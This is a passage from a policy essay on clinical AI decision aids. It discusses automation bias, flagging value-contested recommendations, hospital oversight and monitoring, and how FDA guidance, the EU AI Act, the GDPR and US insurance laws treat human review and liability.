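of the unflagged contested outputs. Here that is 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. A trigger that catches 16 of the 20 cannot make things worse in this way, provided that staff act on its flags. If they ignore half of them, it works like the trigger that catches eight.

Unlike doctors, people who rate headlines online have no responsibility for the result, and they often have little other information, while a doctor has met the patient. Radiology offers closer evidence. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a study in which incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had found unaided. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues also points this way, since clinicians missed more treatments when the software withheld a prediction.

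Pennycook and colleagues removed the implied truth effect in a second study, with 1,568 people, by also marking some true headlines as true. Untagged headlines then looked unchecked rather than verified. A hospital could similarly mark the few unflagged outputs that an ethicist has reviewed, so that staff could more easily tell that nobody has reviewed the unmarked ones. Explaining the system to staff may not be enough, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

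Labels can also lower belief in posts that make true claims, as they did in the experiments on AI-generated images. A flag that does not specify the disagreement might likewise make a family distrust good advice.

### Designs that leave room to disagree

One common proposal is to have clinicians record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians with conventional resources alone scored 75%, those who judged first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. This last difference was not significant overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first. The AI's advice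 contained no planted errors, so the trial cannot show how well judging first protects against bad advice.

When physicians gave their diagnoses first, the AI saw them and, unexpectedly, tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should hide the doctor's answer from the AI until both have finished.

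Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, cite earlier research finding that people who decide before seeing advice can be less likely to accept it, whether or not it is correct. This is a drawback for a diagnosis but matters less for a contested output, where the aim is to keep the options open. Before the recommendation appears, the oncologist could list the treatments they would discuss, so that third-line chemotherapy is already on the list. Patients may also prefer this order. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician made an independent assessment before looking at its output.

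The software could also leave out the recommendation. Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 clinicians from six health systems to decide, under time limits, whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had no help in some cases, a summary of the patient's information in others, and the summary with a recommendation in the rest. Only the summary with a recommendation led to significantly more correct decisions than no help, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The two kinds of help did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising in such a small study. Some clinicians liked having a check on their decisions, and others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

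Those decisions had correct answers. The case for showing only the risk is stronger when the right choice depends on the patient's priorities, as it did for the violinist.

A middle course is to show several options with the values that favour each. For the patient with pancreatic cancer, the screen might list chemotherapy for someone who would accept weeks of side effects for a small chance of longer life, and palliative care alone for someone who puts comfort and time at home first. Janhonen and colleagues describe a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in which a wrong automated diagnosis made readers less accurate. Its researchers recommended showing several possible diagnoses instead of one. Neither that study nor the trials above tested a display of values, which could still steer the reader through its wording or the order of the options.

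Many systems ask for a reason only when a clinician overrides them. Leivaditis and colleagues, for example, propose a framework that requires clinicians to document any material divergence from the software's recommendation. The record is useful, but the requirement makes overriding the software more work than accepting its recommendation, and in the labelling experiment extra work made people leave errors in place. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove the imbalance. For a contested output, "The patient chose this after hearing both options" would be a good reason to accept or override, and "The software recommended it" would be a poor reason to accept. This measure needs a trial, and it will annoy people. Mastrianni and colleagues cite ophthalmologists who disliked a system that made them justify certain decisions. A hospital could limit the requirement to flagged outputs.

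A warning about the advice itself is the measure with the clearest benefit in a trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that repeated the group's earlier design with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and three other language models gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those without the cues, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9. The cues would not work as well for contested outputs, because language models often agree with one another on moral dilemmas and the light could be green for a recommendation that many patients would reject.

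### When the software is better than the doctor

All of these measures encourage clinicians to depart from the software more often, and a critic can object that this will harm patients wherever the software is better than the clinicians. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make a broad version of this argument in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), a perspective in the medical journal *JAMA*. They write that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. They argue that once software is consistently better on its own, a human who corrects it is likely to make the results worse.

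In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised by Medical Economics, teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. A 2024 trial with 50 physicians fits this pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

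The rates that Choudhury and colleagues found show how this can happen. Their participants rejected half of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the correct ones. If software is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, people who behave this way catch 25 errors and reject about 156 correct recommendations. Assuming that they replace wrong advice with a correct decision and correct advice with a wrong one, they do better than simple acceptance only if the software's accuracy, a, satisfies

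0.165 × a < 0.5 × (1 − a)

which means an accuracy below about 75%. Experts would reject fewer correct recommendations, so their break-even point would be higher, but a good enough tool would still pass it.

The errors that automation bias causes also have to be weighed against the errors that software prevents. Leivaditis and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians judged 200 cases of possible knee ligament injury. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors. Automation bias therefore caused about 1.6 errors per 100 judgments. Withdrawing the software would prevent those errors but raise the total from 3.6 to 12.8 per 100.

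In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, the physician Sumant Ranji objects that better performance on separate tasks does not guarantee better care. He points to the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the notes but did not reduce treatment failure. Much of the evidence also comes from simulated patients, as Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge, and two of them have financial interests in medical AI. These are reasons to ask for trials with real patients, but they do not justify a rule that clinicians should always have the last word on a question of fact. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop", but that does not address the finding that involving them can make results worse.

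The reply that the software does better is much weaker for contested outputs, because "better" needs a standard that the people concerned accept. For example, software scored on whether its prescribing follows guidelines could get 100% by following a conditional recommendation for everyone, and still give a substantial minority of patients the wrong treatment. If doctors listened to those patients and departed from the guideline, that would count as an error, so the software would look better than the doctors.

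Leivaditis and colleagues suggest "calibrated reliance", in which a model's influence grows with the evidence that it works for patients like the one being treated. A hospital could apply this separately to each part of an output. For the patient with pancreatic cancer, the software may estimate survival better than the oncologist, and an oncologist who disagrees with a well-tested estimate should have to explain why. The evidence for that estimate doesn't support the word "recommended", so the hospital could remove the word from the screen.

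## Hospital oversight and the law

Only someone with authority over the software can remove the word "recommended" from an oncologist's screen or change the threshold of an ethics trigger. The AI oversight committee usually has that authority, but its members may know more about software than about moral conflict. An ethics trigger would also have to fit within the laws that require hospitals to keep a person in charge of some AI-assisted decisions.

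### Who sets the trigger

A vendor could supply a trigger with its settings already fixed. The vendor knows what the software learned to predict and can compare its performance across many hospitals. A small hospital could hardly build a trigger by itself.

Some settings should not be left to the vendor alone. Deciding how much disagreement makes an output contested is a value judgment, and how many flags are manageable depends on the hospital's staff. The vendor also has a commercial interest in fewer flags, since each one interrupts a doctor and casts doubt on the vendor's product. If doctors complain, the vendor can satisfy them by raising the threshold, and nobody at the hospital would know which cases were no longer being flagged.

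The ethics service should define which conflicts it will review, and the AI oversight committee should control the software and measure the results. Both should approve any change to the threshold for review and record the reason. Nurses and patient representatives should also take part, because they may notice conflicts that doctors miss. Hospitals that do one ethics consultation a year could share this work through a regional network.

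Updates need the same control, because a new version can change the advice in contested cases. A hospital could keep a fixed set of past cases, including contested ones, and run each new version on them before staff use it. The ethics service can then examine any cases where the advice changes. This works only if the contract requires the vendor to announce updates and lets the hospital delay them.

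### What to monitor

The flag rate is the easiest figure to track. If a trigger raises an average of 36 flags a day and the flags are independent, the daily count will vary by chance between about 24 and 48 on most days. If it stays at 60 a day for a week, the software, the patients or the data have probably changed. A fall to five a day is just as important to investigate, though staff are less likely to report it.

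Acceptance and override rates are hard to interpret. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, and to use patterns of disagreement to improve monitoring, training and the model itself. For contested outputs, the committee should also compare the care given to patients with different wishes. Suppose the software recommends palliative care to 200 patients in a year, 50 of whom had asked for more treatment. If 90% of those 50 and 90% of the other 150 receive only palliative care, the patients' wishes apparently make little difference. There may be good medical reasons, but someone should read the 50 records to find out.

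Neither figure shows what the trigger misses, so clinicians and ethicists also need to review a sample of unflagged outputs. As in the silent test, they should concentrate on patients who cannot decide for themselves. If 2% of the unflagged outputs for these patients are contested and reviewers read 100 a week, they would expect to find about eight missed conflicts over four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, they would expect 16. At the old rate, 16 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 such periods. At five minutes per output, four weeks of review would take about 33 hours.

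### Suspending and withdrawing a tool

The AI oversight committee can withdraw a tool, but it may meet only once a month, so the hospital should also name a senior clinician who can suspend a tool immediately. The committee would then decide whether to restore it. Anyone on the staff should be able to ask for a suspension. The ethics service needs a formal right to request a committee review, because it may be the first to notice that one tool keeps causing the same dispute.

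If a hospital suspends the trigger, staff may take the absence of flags to mean that the software has found no conflicts, so the screen should show that the check is off. If the tool often produces contested recommendations, the hospital could also hide them until the trigger works again and leave the risk estimates visible.

Withdrawing a tool completely can harm patients when the tool prevents more errors than it causes, as in the knee injury experiment. A committee that can only switch a tool on or off may therefore wait too long to act. With more options, it could first remove the tool's recommendation or limit the tool to wards where it has performed well. Before buying a tool, a hospital should check that it can make these changes itself, especially if the tool is part of the electronic record.

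### What accreditors ask and hospitals report

The voluntary 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI covers seven areas, including governance, ongoing quality monitoring, risk and bias checks, staff training, and voluntary reporting of safety events. The American Medical Association's governance toolkit, also voluntary and published that year, covers executive accountability, vendor evaluation, and monitoring.

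Many American hospitals report doing at least part of this work. In the 2024 survey by Chang and colleagues, about four in five hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated it for accuracy or monitored it after introduction, and about three-quarters said they checked it for bias. These figures are self-reported, and "monitoring" could mean anything from a daily dashboard to an annual check. Accuracy and bias checks would also miss a value judgment that meets the developer's standard of accuracy and applies equally to every group.

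### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January. According to the law firm Covington, software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

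1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from similar equipment.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It is intended to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

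An image reader is a device because it fails the first criterion, and a tool that advises patients directly is a device because it fails the third. Software that reads the record of the patient with pancreatic cancer and advises the oncologist could be exempt, depending mainly on how it presents its advice.

The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring that software remain an aid. But it concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and experiments on automation bias suggest that they do not always do it.

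The criterion also gives little guidance on values. Suppose the screen shows, with references, that third-line chemotherapy would add three weeks of life on average and cause severe side effects in 40% of patients. The oncologist can check both figures but cannot see how the software weighed them in recommending against treatment. According to Covington, the FDA's 2026 guidance emphasizes information that matters for the decision and warns against information overload. A sentence explaining how the software weighs survival against side effects would suit both aims.

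### What the 2026 guidance changed

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave the clinician a single recommendation instead of a list of options. As Covington explains, this forced developers to add options even when only one made sense. The agency now says it will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The software may still legally be a device.

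The FDA's reading of the law has changed less than this might suggest. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* notes that under both versions of the guidance, software fails the third criterion if it provides a specific output or directive on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns that software offering one recommendation when others are appropriate would still be a device.

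This condition matters for contested outputs because they usually arise when more than one option is medically reasonable. The language models that Chandak and colleagues tested nearly always recommended a single option even then. A product for clinicians that did the same would apparently not qualify for the leniency, so a developer who wants to avoid device regulation has a reason to show several options, which would also help the patient.

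The incentive is weaker than it looks, because the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate." National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In the pancreatic cancer case, a developer might call palliative care the only appropriate option because third-line chemotherapy helps so little. The patient and some oncologists would disagree. The developer makes this judgment before selling the software, so the same judgment applies to every patient with a similar record.

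The FDA also changed its reasoning about urgent decisions. In 2022 it held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion. It now argues that such software may fail the fourth, because the clinician may have no time to review the basis for the advice. The practical result is much the same. Covington notes that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. National Law Review found that at least one passage still ties urgency to the third criterion, which may be an oversight.

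JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes that the FDA removed automation bias and urgency from its discussion of what counts as a recommendation, and concludes that clinicians can use software in more ways without making it a device. That may be true for automation bias, but the FDA only moved urgency to another criterion. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the FDA's updates incremental, which seems more accurate.

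The guidance does not address AI, although the FDA presented it as focused on AI, according to Covington. Developers of language-model advisers therefore do not know what would satisfy the fourth criterion. A model can write a plausible explanation for its advice, but the explanation may not show what led to that advice.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest general requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is part of a medical device, or is one itself, if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The current device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

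European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the text on human oversight. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to this task must be able to do five things, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
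- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

This effectively gives the oncologist a right to reject the advice and enough information to do so sensibly. Article 14 does not require the oncologist to examine every output or consult anyone else. Its only mandatory second check is for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. The EU's legislators could have required a similar second opinion on some medical recommendations but did not.

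The duty on automation bias is also limited. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes an uneven division of responsibility between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but awareness may achieve little, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in the first trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues.

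As the deployer, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority under Article 26. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. This would be much easier for a hospital that has already named someone with the power to suspend a tool.

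### When the European rules apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | A duty to support staff in learning about AI, which the amendments softened |
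| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For most medical decision aids, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 will therefore not apply until August 2028. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards or it is intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals. Hospitals that want override rights and stop buttons sooner will need to put them in the contract.

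The rules for medical devices may change again. While Parliament was negotiating the amendments, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed a proposal to move medical devices to a different part of Annex I. The devices would still have been labelled high-risk, but the Act's requirements would have applied to them only through device law. In the final text, legislators moved machinery but not medical devices.

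The European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove requirements duplicated in device law and the AI Act, and wants health institutions to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices. TÜV-Verband, a German association whose members test and certify products, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The warning may be right, but the association's members would also lose work if independent checks became rarer.

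Strict rules can also deprive patients of useful software. The Dutch trade publication ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* reports that OpenEvidence, a language-model adviser that 42% of American doctors reportedly use, has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026. The company said it could not realistically meet the duties for high-risk systems. It withdrew before the postponement, and its explanation does not prove that the rules are too strict.

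### Rights to an explanation or a human decision

Patients in the EU have two possible routes to challenge an AI-assisted decision, and many contested outputs fall between them.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can often demand human intervention, express their view and contest the result. If an oncologist reads the software's advice, talks with the patient and then decides, the decision is not solely automated.

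The line between software advice and an automated decision is less clear when clinicians always follow the software. In a 2023 case on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. A surgical risk score that routinely determines who is offered an operation looks similar, but it is unsettled how far the ruling applies to hospitals.

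The AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask the deployer about the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. A human may have made the decision, but it must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or rights. The right covers only high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and only where no other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc takes this last condition to mean that the GDPR's right to an explanation comes first.

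Annex III, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists a few healthcare uses: emergency patient triage, risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, and public authorities' tools for deciding who is eligible for healthcare services. In a European Commission example, software that checks whether people are eligible for a mammogram before inviting them is high-risk. Software that only identifies people in need of preventive care is not, unless its output is used to set priorities.

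The patient with pancreatic cancer has neither right in most cases. The oncologist made the decision, so the GDPR's rule on automated decisions does not apply. The software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because its use is listed in Annex III. Ordinary medical law still entitles the patient to hear about reasonable alternatives.

### Insurance denials

Some American laws require human review whenever a decision has a particular outcome. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies when health insurers use AI or other software to judge whether care is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on that ground, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software also may not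 base its conclusion solely on group data. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgment.

This trigger is mandatory and avoids several problems with the others. Anyone can recognise a denial, so nobody has to predict which outputs will be contested or rely on the software's confidence. Approvals need no review, which limits the workload and reserves the protection for cases where the patient would lose something.

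But the trigger covers only the insurer. If the insurer's software finds third-line chemotherapy medically unnecessary, a California physician must make the decision. If a hospital's decision aid recommends palliative care and the oncologist never requests the chemotherapy, no denial occurs and nobody has to review anything, even though the patient goes without the drug just as they would after an insurer's denial.

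No published study appears to have measured whether SB 1120 has changed denials or their quality. Older evidence suggests that requiring a clinician to make the decision is not enough to ensure a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes each, the reviews would have required about 70 people working full time over the same period. Cigna disputed the account and said that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. SB 1120 requires reviewers to consider the patient's history, which would be hard to do in 1.2 seconds.

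Medicare Advantage, the private insurance option for older and disabled Americans, provides another indication. Federal rules already require a physician or other suitable professional to review any denial based on medical necessity. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that the plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only about 12% of the denials, and the plans partly or fully reversed about 82% of those appealed. People probably appeal the weakest denials, so the others may have been better decisions. Still, clinician review had let through many denials that the plans later reversed at least in part.

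An ethics trigger could fail in the same way if a consultant had to clear hundreds of flags a day. Hospitals could guard against this by recording how long each review takes and whether the reviewer spoke to the patient.

### Liability

Medical negligence law generally requires doctors to act as a reasonably competent colleague would, and using software does not normally shift that responsibility to the vendor. For contested outputs, the more relevant duty is to inform the patient. The UK Supreme Court, for example, held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. An oncologist who follows an AI's sound recommendation of palliative care but never mentions chemotherapy could breach that duty even if the AI's survival estimate was accurate.

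Suing the vendor would be harder. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, makes clear that software is a product. Injured people will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and software that calculates the risks correctly but weighs them differently from the patient might not be defective.

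Triggers also create a liability problem for hospitals. If a flag warned that a patient had asked for treatment to continue and nobody acted on it, the record would be strong evidence against the hospital. A hospital without a trigger would have no such record. Lawyers may therefore advise against installing one, or doctors may dismiss flags quickly with a standard phrase. Recording a short, truthful reason for each dismissal protects the hospital and the patient better than a standard phrase, since it can show that the doctor talked with the patient and what the patient chose.

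### Human review is not ethics review

None of these American or European AI rules requires ethics review. The FDA's criteria concern whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. The AI Act requires competent people to oversee the system, the GDPR can require a human to intervene, and SB 1120 requires a licensed clinician to decide. An oncologist working alone could satisfy the rules that apply to the cancer case without asking whether the disagreement was about facts or values.

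Some existing rules on ethics review apply whether or not AI is involved. In 1992 the Joint Commission began requiring accredited hospitals to have a way of addressing ethical issues in patient care, but it did not specify which cases should be reviewed. Texas law goes further by requiring an ethics or medical committee to review a doctor's refusal to continue life-sustaining treatment that an incapacitated patient's representative wants. If the committee sides with the doctor and no other provider accepts the patient, the hospital may stop treatment after a waiting period. Because the doctor's refusal triggers the review, software's advice to withdraw treatment would not trigger it unless a doctor adopted that advice over the representative's objection.

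A hospital that wants contested outputs referred to its ethics service must therefore adopt its own policy, as Kaohsiung Medical University Hospital did for requests to withdraw life support. Such a policy could become binding under European law. Article 14 lets the provider identify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, and Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions required staff to refer unresolved conflicts of values to the ethics service, referral would become a legal duty for the hospital once the rules apply. Because the provider would write the trigger, the hospital should negotiate its wording before buying the software.
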